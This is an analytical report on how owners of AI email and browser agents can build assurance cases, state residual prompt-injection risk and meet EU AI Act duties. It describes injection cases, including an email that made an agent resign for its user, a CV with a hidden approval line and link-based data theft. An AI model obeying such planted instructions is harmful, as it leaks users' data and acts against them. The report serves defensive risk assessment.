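The red team's times then go into a model of the risk. In simplified notation, the extra expected damage per year is

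*U* = *aD* ∫ [*s*(*t*) − *b*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The chance of success after time *t* is *s*(*t*) with the safeguarded assistant and *b*(*t*) with no assistant. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and would get them in ten days from an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after 50 days. The more novices give up before then, the more the risk falls.

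Safeguards may also fail suddenly after release, for example because someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. In a simulation using example values, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold after such an event. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month figure arbitrarily.

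This makes the reasoning much easier to inspect than a list of attack success rates. But the bottom of the tree is largely expert judgement. Experts decide whether the harmful requests are representative, how many attempts to expect and whether the model's assumptions are conservative. Two of these assumptions are that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the assumptions are false, though they think all can be made conservative. They call the calculation a toy model and warn against trusting a case that depends heavily on its details.

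AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents its method as one way to connect safeguard tests with release decisions. The developer in its example is hypothetical, so the paper shows how to build a safety case but provides no evidence that any real product is safe.

Developers' own reports have the opposite problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives measured success rates for injection attacks, both per attempt and over repeated attempts. To apply these rates to the email assistant, its owner has to assume that hostile emails resemble the test attacks, that the assistant's instructions and tools do not make the model easier to attack, and that attackers will not adapt. The owner also has to estimate how much harm a successful attack would do, which OpenAI cannot know. The card can therefore supply evidence for only one branch of the owner's case.

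The safety case for misuse would be hard to adapt to the email assistant. Clymer and colleagues note that their approach is difficult to justify when an attacker needs only a few requests or can do harm quickly. A hostile email has to work only once, and the price list can be lost in seconds, so a promise to respond within a month would offer little protection.

Measuring the attacker's time is also less informative here. A novice in the misuse case has to keep evading the safeguards throughout a long project, but someone who spends 200 hours finding a working injection can send it to 10,000 inboxes, or 72 seconds of effort per inbox. The owner's case has to depend more on permissions and limits on outgoing data, where the relevant evidence concerns ordinary software.

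### What proof can add

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, so nobody has to guess which inputs attackers will choose. It used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

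The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and the proof checker Rocq verified each step. Rocq rejects any proof with a faulty step, so the check does not depend on Claude reasoning reliably. Claude also found and patched bugs.

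EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points into the libraries, any input smaller than 64 MB leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. It does not rule out other kinds of bug. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

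Proofs can also cover more ambitious properties than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the unmodified machine code of the main implementation of the Signal messaging protocol has security properties including secrecy and authentication. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof checker Lean checks these lines, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

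For the email assistant, a proof could show that the mail program never releases a message to an address missing from the user's list, and that the software removes every outside link from an answer. Both results would hold however an attacker worded an email. Proving that the language model ignores hidden instructions would first require an exact definition of an instruction that the user did not want followed, and nobody has one.

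The definition can be wrong for ordinary software as well. If a programmer had written a formal specification using the incomplete definition of a link that Copilot's filter relied on, the filter would have passed verification and EchoLeak would still have worked. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, argue that because proofs have become easier to produce, the difficulty is now in choosing the right specification and assumptions.

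A formally checked gate for agents can still let many unsafe actions through. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) had a model propose actions on a test file system and allowed each one only if Lean confirmed that it met stated conditions. The gate blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, well above the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns but short of the 95% target. It blocked no legitimate destructive actions. Lean checked the conditions correctly, but they did not cover the remaining third of the unsafe actions. Koomullil could use the log to identify which conditions to extend.

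Some gates enforce a decision that another model has made. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) let an agent change cloud infrastructure only after a panel of AI validators had approved the change. Software can check that the right validators signed, but the quality of their judgement has to be tested. In tests, the panel reduced approvals of unsafe changes from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3%. He and Yu warn that validators built on the same model family may make the same mistake, and that hostile text in the material they review can also hijack them. An assurance case should therefore put the gate and the validators' judgement in separate branches.

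A proof also depends on what the program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib turned up a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program ran on. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a firm known for formal verification. Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), stressed the need to document exactly what a firm has verified, against which specification and on what assumptions. An owner who finds the word "verified" in a product description should ask for that documentation before using the product as evidence.

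### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want to release the system. They start from the conclusion that it is secure and look for supporting evidence, so they may miss or explain away evidence against it. Critics can reasonably ask whether the finished document only makes an earlier decision look rigorous. An argument tree with a box for every claim can also seem complete even if its writers never thought of the attack that will succeed.

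Independent review is the usual answer. In the process Yu and colleagues describe, the developer prepares and checks the case, and a certification authority decides whether to accept it. The reviewer has less reason than the developer to want a favourable result but also knows less about the system. Long cases make the review harder. The case for one air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers given that much material may comment on the presentation instead of the argument. Yu and colleagues also tried four language models from 2024 and 2025 as reviewers. The models found some real problems, but they also invented facts or gave advice too general to be useful, and the team concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

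A second set of people should attack the system itself. The red team that Clymer and colleagues describe receives a bonus for successful attacks and owns no shares in the developer, since a shareholder would profit from a test that found few problems and an early release. The developer also replaces contractors who do much worse than the rest, in case they have become bored. An email assistant's owner could likewise ask whether a security firm hopes to win the next contract from the company whose product it is testing.

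Authors can also record doubts inside the case, using the notation's extension for counter-arguments, which are called defeaters. A rebutting defeater challenges the argument with a supported argument of its own, for instance that the assistant can also send calendar invitations, so mail is not the only way out. An undercutting defeater adds a fact that weakens the argument, such as that the red team tested last year's model. The claim might still be true, but the evidence no longer shows it. Each doubt stays on the record until someone answers it, and a reviewer short of time can read the doubts first.

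None of this helps much if the authors can redefine success after a bad result, so they should write down in advance what would void the case, such as a single message to an address that is not on the list. If that message goes out, the owner has to withdraw the claim or openly break the rule. Review and recorded doubts still depend on somebody's diligence, so conditions that software can detect are the strongest protection against wishful thinking, although they work only for failures that somebody foresaw.

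### When evidence expires

The age of a test result matters less than what has changed since the test. The email assistant's owner could list the changes that would invalidate each piece of evidence.

| Change | Evidence that no longer counts |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces or retrains the model | Measured success rates of injection attacks |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | Claims that the red team covered the likely attacks |
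| A programmer changes the mail program or the link filter | Tests and proofs of the old version |
| The assistant gains a tool or connects to a new service | The list of ways out |
| The user starts writing to many new outside contacts | Estimates of the risk from existing contacts |

A new attack email can weaken test results for the mail program, but it does not weaken a proof about the program, as long as the program is unchanged and the proof's assumptions still hold. Anthropic's proofs concern compiled code, so a changed library needs a new proof. However, the proofs for 239 entry points took a few weeks, which suggests that repeating the work would be practical for owners.

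Evidence about the model can expire without the owner doing anything, because the provider may update a hosted model or attackers may share a technique. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists new methods of circumventing safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users can do with a model. Strictly speaking, the 3/*n* bound starts again from *n* = 0 after the model changes. An automated test can repeat 3,000 trials overnight, but skilled people need longer to look for attacks that suit the new model.

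Clymer and colleagues therefore have their red team continue for as long as the assistant is in use, and the team may search the internet for new techniques as a real attacker would. They forecast the risk only one month ahead, which matches the time the developer has to respond. By the same principle, a forecast for the email assistant would cover a much shorter period. If a theft takes seconds, evidence about the model's resistance is useful only while the owner can detect a change and switch off outgoing mail before an attacker exploits it. An owner who cannot react that fast should not let the claim depend on the model's resistance.

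## How should the remaining risk be stated, and who accepts it?

The assurance case for the email assistant had a gap. An attacker who has hijacked a supplier's account might still get the assistant to email out a private file. If the owner wants to run the assistant anyway, someone has to write down what harm that could cause, and someone with the authority to accept that risk must do so.

### A vague statement and a precise one

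A vague statement might read: "Our assistant uses multiple layers of protection against prompt injection. No system is completely secure, so some risk remains and users should stay vigilant." This would be true of both a good assistant and a terrible one. A manager who signed it would be accepting the risk of a lost price list, a forged invoice and a leaked salary letter without having considered any of them.

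A usable statement is specific enough to turn out wrong. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Entry | Statement for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| System and version | Email assistant 2.3, with the model, tools and permissions installed on 1 December 2026 |
| Attacker | An outsider who can email the user, can rehearse on a copy of the assistant and may have hijacked an existing contact's account. Employees and administrators are not covered |
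| Harm | The assistant sends false messages in the user's name, deletes mail, or mails private files to a hijacked contact |
| Likelihood and basis | An outside team that knew the defences hijacked the assistant in 6 of 3,000 attempts (0.2%). Staff find about 40 hostile emails a month, which would mean about one hijacking a year. There is no estimate for new kinds of attack |
| Worst case if every probabilistic layer fails | The attacker obtains the whole inbox and the 120 files in the sales folder, and can write to all 300 contacts |
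| Conditions | An administrator keeps the recipient check on, staff keep personnel files out of the sales folder, and the user reads each message before approving it |
| Owner | The head of sales, who can switch off outgoing mail |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the model, tools or permissions change or someone publishes a new attack that works |

The likelihood is the least reliable entry. Even if the 3,000 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%, or two hijackings a year. The staff also count only the hostile emails they notice. The entry gives its basis, so a reader can see these weaknesses, which the word "low" would have hidden. VentureBeat's widely varying figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the basis matters.

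The owner can describe the worst case without estimating probabilities. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools. To fill in the entry, the owner assumes that the model's training, the filter and the user's approval all fail, and asks what ordinary software would still block. In the example, the recipient check would still keep files from going to a new address. The owner may also discover that the inbox contains salary letters, and could then decide to change the design before anyone signs.

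A condition is useful only if people can meet it and somebody can check that they do. A program can search the sales folder for personnel files every night, but nobody can check whether users are "vigilant". A requirement that users approve each message can be only partly checked, because the software can record that the user clicked but not that they read the text.

### OpenAI's statement on Atlas

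Vendors' public statements about their products tend to fall between these two examples. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described the defences of Atlas, a web browser with an agent that could view pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for injections. The attacker could test an injection on a simulated victim, read the victim's reasoning and improve the text before committing to it.

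In one attack it found, a malicious email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then released a newly trained model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

OpenAI admits that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". It also lists serious possible consequences, including sending money and deleting files in the cloud. But it doesn't quantify the protection. It gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so readers learn that Atlas became harder to attack but not how hard it was at either point.

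OpenAI leaves three precautions to users: keeping the agent logged out of websites where possible, reading its confirmation requests carefully, and giving it specific instructions instead of telling it to handle their email however it sees fit. This advice is of limited use for an inbox, because a logged-out agent cannot read the mail and the user in the resignation example had given a specific instruction. The remaining safeguard is the confirmation request, which protects only users who read it carefully.

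As a product description, the statement is out of date, because OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. But the risk remains, because the ChatGPT desktop app gained a built-in browser that can log into accounts, and agents can also use a separate browser on OpenAI's servers (The Next Web, 2026). Attacks also continued. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails.

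OpenAI has since published injection success rates in its system cards, which fills part of the gap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) also describes the threat differently, reporting that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a con artist persuades someone to do something harmful. A filter that looks for obvious commands would probably miss many of these attacks.

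### Anthropic's statement on browser use

In November 2025, Anthropic made its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, available to all Max subscribers and published test results. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without the extension's safeguards, 8.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The original safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and improved ones to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

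This is much more informative than OpenAI's statement, but Anthropic calculated the 1.4% as a share of all attacks, not as the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds in a given environment. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 1.4% chance of success, that attacker would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. If a few environments accounted for most of the successes, that chance would be much lower. An owner would need the results for each environment to know which case is closer to the truth.

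Anthropic has since published a lower attack success rate, below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 with current safeguards, in its user help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. That is less than a seventeenth of the earlier rate, but the page does not give the number of attempts, so the two may not be comparable. The Decoder reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios with the newer Claude Opus 5. By the calculation in the previous section, 129 independent scenarios without a successful attack support an upper bound of about 2.3%, so this result alone could not confirm a rate as low as 0.08%.

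The help page gives users much more cautionary advice than the November announcement did. Anthropic warns there that the risk "is not zero" and that a successful attack could lead to stolen data. It strongly advises against using the extension to manage finances, handle contracts, process medical information, open work accounts with sensitive company data, or visit sites that contain other people's personal information. An ordinary office inbox could involve all five. A company that followed this advice could hardly use the extension as its email assistant, even though the announcement illustrated the threat with Claude reading email and drafting replies to meeting requests.

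The page also says, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude". It recommends reviewing proposed actions before approving them, but by default the extension's side panel has Claude screen its own actions and pause only when something needs approval. Users who want to review every action have to change the setting.

### Scoring the risk before and after controls

An owner may also want to show how much each control reduced the risk. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this with attack-defence trees. The tree's root is the attacker's goal, its branches are ways to reach that goal, and each defence is attached to the step it makes harder. The paper's main example is a hospital assistant that an attacker manipulates into giving harmful medical guidance.

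The attack has two stages. The attacker first has to gain control of the channel that carries prompts to the model, for instance by hijacking a user's computer or stealing an access key. These are the preconditions, and any one of them is enough. The attacker then carries out the injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi score how easy each step is with a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws:

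*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The four factors represent how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to act. A higher *E* means an easier attack. For example, *AC* is 0.77 for an attack of low complexity and 0.44 for one of high complexity. The scores for each step come from published flaws that resemble it, not from tests of the hospital assistant.

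An attacker will choose the easiest precondition, so the first stage takes the highest score among the preconditions. The attacker has to complete both stages, so the whole path takes the lower of the two stage scores. If most of the preconditions have high complexity, the injection counts as highly complex too.

| Controls | Preconditions | Injection | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
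| Harden one precondition, the user's computer | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Harden the injection stage only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Hardening the user's computer helps only a little because the attacker can steal a password instead. Hardening every precondition lowers the path score to 1.62. Adding human approval of high-impact actions, which Nagaraja and Bahsi place at their highest cost level, then does not change the score. They consider this result useful because it keeps an owner from paying for redundant controls.

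However, the unchanged score does not show that human approval is useless, because the rule for combining the stages simply takes the lowest score. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of passing each of two independent stages, the chance of passing both is one in a hundred. Taking the lower of the two would give one in ten, as if there were only one stage. CVSS scores are not probabilities, so multiplying them would not be right either.

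The tree would also look different for the email assistant, because a stranger can put text in front of the model just by sending an email. The score for the preconditions would therefore stay at 3.89 however well the owner protected passwords and computers, and only the injection stage could lower the path score. One way to bring that stage down to 2.22 is to put untrusted text in marked fields, but Nasr and colleagues broke Spotlighting, a defence of the same kind. The score falls by 43% because an analyst has relabelled the attack as highly complex, even if the defence barely slows a skilled attacker.

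### What the score leaves out

Monitoring, logging and audits do not change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that these measures do not make it harder to carry out one successful attack, and treat them as a separate way of reducing risk. They also hold the harm constant when comparing controls, so restricting the email assistant to one folder would not change the score either.

This keeps the score simple, but it misses the effect of detection on repeated attempts. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of at least one success. If an alert leads staff to block the sender after 20 failures, the chance falls to about 4%, even though each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. The benefit disappears if the attacker can continue from a new address.

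The score also misses the value of a quick response, which can be great if the harm occurs slowly and almost nothing if it occurs fast. Suppose a hijacked assistant forwards ten files an hour from a sales folder of 120. If staff switch off outgoing mail within an hour, they save at least 110 files. But if the thief wants only the price list and takes it first, the same response saves nothing that matters.

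The owner could add to the residual-risk statement how long the harm takes, how long the alert takes, and how long staff need to act on the alert. A drill on a Sunday night would give a more accurate figure for staff response time than an estimate made in a meeting.

### Who can accept the risk?

The person who signs the risk statement should understand it, be accountable for any loss and be able to switch the system off. The engineer who built the filter may understand the risk best but has no authority over the price list. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a personal incentive to accept the risk rather than delay the launch. Even the head of sales can accept only losses that the company has made the sales department responsible for.

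| Harm | Who bears the loss | Who can accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor obtains the price list | The company | The head of sales |
| A false message persuades a colleague to ignore a security alert | The company | The head of security |
| A customer's confidential contract leaks | The customer, and the company if the customer claims damages | The customer, after the company has explained the risk |
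| A supplier pays a forged invoice sent in the user's name | The supplier | Nobody at the company |

A vendor can accept risks to its own money and reputation, but it cannot sensibly accept the customer's risk because it does not know what is in the customer's inbox or how much harm a leak would do. It can only provide the information the customer needs to decide, such as the attack success rate and the conditions under which it was measured.

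OpenAI leaves much of this decision to users. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a standard warning label for features with risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with those risks and should be able to choose. That is a good argument when someone connects a private account that holds only their own information, but almost any inbox also contains other people's secrets. An employee whose company has installed the assistant may not have much choice. Users also cannot judge how large the risk is from a label that gives no attack success rate.

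Anthropic's sentence about responsibility raises the same problem. The user controls some of the risk, since only the user or their employer decides which accounts the agent can reach. But only the vendor can retrain the model, improve the classifiers or notice the same attack on many customers at once. It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party controls than to assign every action to the user.

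A contract can divide the cost of an attack between vendor and customer, but the supplier who paid the forged invoice has not signed either company's terms. Whether the supplier can recover the money depends on the law. The EU's AI Act also has its own test of acceptable residual risk for high-risk systems. The company could protect outsiders by stopping the assistant from writing to suppliers, or by asking suppliers to confirm any change of bank details by telephone. Insurance would help pay for a forged invoice but would not restore the confidentiality of a leaked contract.

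### The decision not to deploy

Sometimes nobody should accept the remaining risk. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. An owner who follows this suggestion may have to decide against using one.

The owner can start with the worst case. If the people who would bear the loss could accept it, its exact likelihood matters much less, and the owner can reasonably deploy the assistant. Otherwise, the owner has to show that the loss is sufficiently unlikely, which is very hard when the defence depends on how a model responds to text from a stranger. For example, a law firm's client in a secret takeover might tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak per year. If attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, a single hostile email that could cause the leak would carry twice the risk the client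 allows for the whole year.

The firm can still use language models. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* interprets the NCSC's advice as possibly requiring limits on what the models are used for. The law firm could let the assistant summarise internal mail but keep outsiders' messages away from it, or let it read everything but give it no way to send anything out. Such limits can make the assistant much less useful. The proposal to reduce an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as its author acknowledged, according to The Record.

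OpenAI offers something similar as a setting called Lockdown Mode. It uses ordinary software to turn off ChatGPT's agent mode, live web access, file downloads and several other features, so an injected instruction cannot use them to send data out. OpenAI released it to business and institutional customers in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. OpenAI disables some features entirely because it cannot give strong deterministic guarantees for them, which applies David C's rule to individual features. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users.

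Lockdown Mode closes off ways to steal data but cannot stop prompt injection, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Hidden text could still falsify a summary. Most office workers could tolerate that, but a lawyer who relied on the summary for a court deadline might not.

Refusing to deploy the assistant has risks too. Staff who read all their mail themselves will sometimes fall for a scam, and some may paste confidential messages into a private chatbot account that the company cannot monitor. The owner should compare the assistant with what people would actually do without it, which may be less secure than the official procedure.

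### Does layering justify deployment or excuse haste?

The best argument for deployment is that companies already accept similar risks. They let employees open mail from strangers even though some will fall for a scam, and they contain the damage with payment limits, training and a quick response. OpenAI likens prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web. If an agent resisted hostile emails better than a tired employee does, and had narrower permissions, letting it handle the email instead could reduce the total risk. Companies that wait for proof of how a model will behave might wait for decades.

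Limited releases can also make a product safer. Anthropic first offered its extension as a research preview, improved the safeguards, and then opened it to more customers. The improved safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 on its own. OpenAI likewise adds attacks it observes in the real world to its testing, which requires a product that people use.

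The comparison with scams, which The Decoder calls misleading, is weak in at least one respect. Copies of an assistant with the same model and settings are much more alike than employees are. While an email that fools one employee may not fool the next, an attacker who finds a working injection may be able to use it against thousands of companies on the same day.

Critics of layering can argue that it gives a vendor no stopping point, because the vendor can always add another filter and describe any number of them as defence in depth without stating how much protection would be enough. Layers can also add little protection. The safeguards in Anthropic's original preview lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 percentage points, which a reader could not have learned from an announcement that merely listed them.

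Layering can also shift work to people who are unlikely to do it. After Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, named "Watch Mode" as one of its protections, according to Fortune (2025). Watch Mode is meant to keep users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) credits OpenAI with serious effort but remains sceptical of browser agents in general. Willison recalls that average computer users never really learned to avoid viruses, and that phones have done much better because they tightly restrict what software can do.

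David C compares language models to SQL databases, which websites adopted widely before most of them had dealt with SQL injection. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. The same could happen with language models, except that web developers already had a cure and only had to use it.

The case for deployment is convincing when deterministic limits keep the worst possible harm within what the people who would bear it have accepted. An assistant that can only show summaries to its user meets that condition in many offices. The case is much less convincing for an agent that can act in every account where the user is logged in, because the layers only reduce the probability of a successful attack, and nobody can estimate that probability for new attacks. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, asks whether agents can ever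 operate safely across the open web, and owners do not yet have good grounds to answer yes for agents with such broad permissions.

A customer can check whether a vendor rushed a launch by asking which result would have delayed it. Anthropic's preview suggests that the company held back a wider release until the safeguards improved, but the announcement did not specify what rate would have been too high. The owner of the email assistant can include such a limit in the residual-risk statement before anyone signs it. For example, the statement could require outgoing mail to stay off after two hijackings in a year until an outside team has tested the assistant again.

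## Does European law require prevention?

Two European Union laws limit the remaining risk that owners of some AI systems may accept, even if they have documented it, but neither law requires a guarantee that attacks will fail. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attack and leaves their providers some choice of measures. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general, comes closer to requiring prevention because it bars products with known exploitable vulnerabilities from the market.

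The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement applies only to high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that these include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems that pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. An email assistant in a sales office would normally fall outside these categories, but a tool that scores job applications would be high-risk. David C's example of a CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate is therefore an attack on a high-risk system. A company that repurposed its email assistant to sort applicants could take on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market.

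These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

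### The five verbs in Article 15(5)

Under the requirement reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "resilient" when outsiders without permission exploit a weakness to change what a system produces, how well it works or what it is used for. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For vulnerabilities specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

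The Act does not define the five verbs. For the CV tool, they might mean the following.

| Verb | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Software gives the model only the text that a person would see on the page |
| Detect | Software flags CVs that contain invisible text |
| Respond | The tool withholds the score and alerts the recruiter |
| Resolve | Staff remove the hidden text, score the CV again and check earlier decisions |
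| Control | The tool cannot invite or reject anyone, so a false score goes no further than the recruiter's screen |

The preventive measure in the table stops white text on a white background, but not a visible sentence that influences the model. A provider therefore needs to know whether the Act requires more prevention.

Some of the wording suggests that prevention is a duty. The five verbs are joined by "and", so a provider would need measures of all five kinds. On this reading, "where appropriate" would excuse only measures against attacks that do not threaten the system. The summary on the Commission's page mentions only "measures to prevent cyber-attacks", though the Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding. But "where appropriate" could equally apply to each verb separately. A provider with no suitable way to prevent an attack could then rely on detecting and containing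 it.

These readings differ less in practice than they appear to. A measure to prevent an attack does not have to succeed every time, just as a seat belt is a measure to prevent injury even though some passengers still get hurt. A filter that stops nine in ten injections could therefore satisfy the stricter reading. A provider who follows the looser reading must still make the whole system resilient, because "where appropriate" does not qualify that duty. The most natural interpretation is that a provider must consider prevention for each relevant attack and needs a good reason to leave it out.

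Nolte and colleagues argue that an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity cannot mean full resistance, because nobody can anticipate every type of attack and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while Article 15(5) requires only that they be "resilient" to attacks. From this difference they infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, which a provider can control less well than its own mistakes. That inference is open to doubt, because "as resilient as possible" also excuses providers from doing the impossible, which "resilient" alone does not.

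The Digital Omnibus uses stronger language than Article 15(5). It adds a ban on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. An explanatory recital lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Probabilistic controls can therefore be enough even under a rule that requires reliable prevention. Article 15(5) does not contain the word "reliably", so it would be odd to read it as more demanding.

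The Act's list does not name prompt injection. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the list suits agents poorly because it concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at specific points, and misses cases in which an agent combines individually harmless actions into a harmful result. These omissions may not matter much legally, because a hidden instruction is arguably an input designed to make the model err, which is on the list, and Nolte and colleagues treat the list as non-exhaustive.

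They also propose a test: a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when a program with fixed rules replaced the model. Prompt injection meets this test. Hidden keywords in a CV could fool a program that counts keywords, but that program could not follow a hidden instruction.

The requirement applies to the whole system, not just the model, so permissions and other ordinary software can help meet it. Nolte and colleagues suggest assessing each component individually and then combining the results. That alone could miss attacks like EchoLeak, which depended on how several of Copilot's components worked together.

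### Acceptable risk under Article 9(5)

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. The provider makes the judgement first and documents it, and the authorities can challenge it.

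Article 9(5) also sets an order of preference. A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need, and train them if necessary.

This order supports prevention more strongly than the verbs in Article 15(5) do. Suppose a recruitment agent can read CVs, search personnel files and send invitations. In a safer design, a separate reader with no tools would score each CV, so an instruction hidden in a CV could not make the agent send out another applicant's records. Because that design is technically feasible, a provider that kept the general agent and added filters would have to explain why it had not used the safer design. A hidden instruction could still make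 the reader score a CV too highly, but the provider could reasonably mitigate that risk, for example by having a recruiter reread the highest-scoring CVs.

Under the AI Act, a leak of applicants' medical details would count as a harm because it would threaten their right to privacy. The loss of a price list would probably not count, however much it cost the company. A head of sales and someone applying the Act could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

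A provider's judgement can also become outdated. Nolte and colleagues point out that risk management under the Act is continuous and has to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If designs like CaMeL become common, it will be harder for a provider to call the risk of a less secure design acceptable.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

Providers are supposed to learn what "appropriate" means in practice from harmonised standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025, but the one for Article 15(5) is still a draft. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, appeared in May 2026. A free sample includes its table of contents, introduction, scope and some of its definitions, but only the headings of clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements.

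The headings suggest how the drafting committee understood the five verbs. Clause 10 has separate subclauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control for each kind of attack in Article 15(5), so the committee evidently expects providers to consider prevention each time. The draft defines a control as a measure to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of attacks. Restricting an assistant to one folder would therefore count as control, even though it may protect the company better than a preventive filter.

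The draft gives generative models far less space. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its subclause on threats to generative models, including large language models, is about one page long in a document of more than fifty. The table of contents does not divide that subclause by the five verbs. A short subclause may be enough if it builds on the measures for other attacks, but providers of language model systems will find fewer dedicated rules than providers concerned about poisoned training data.

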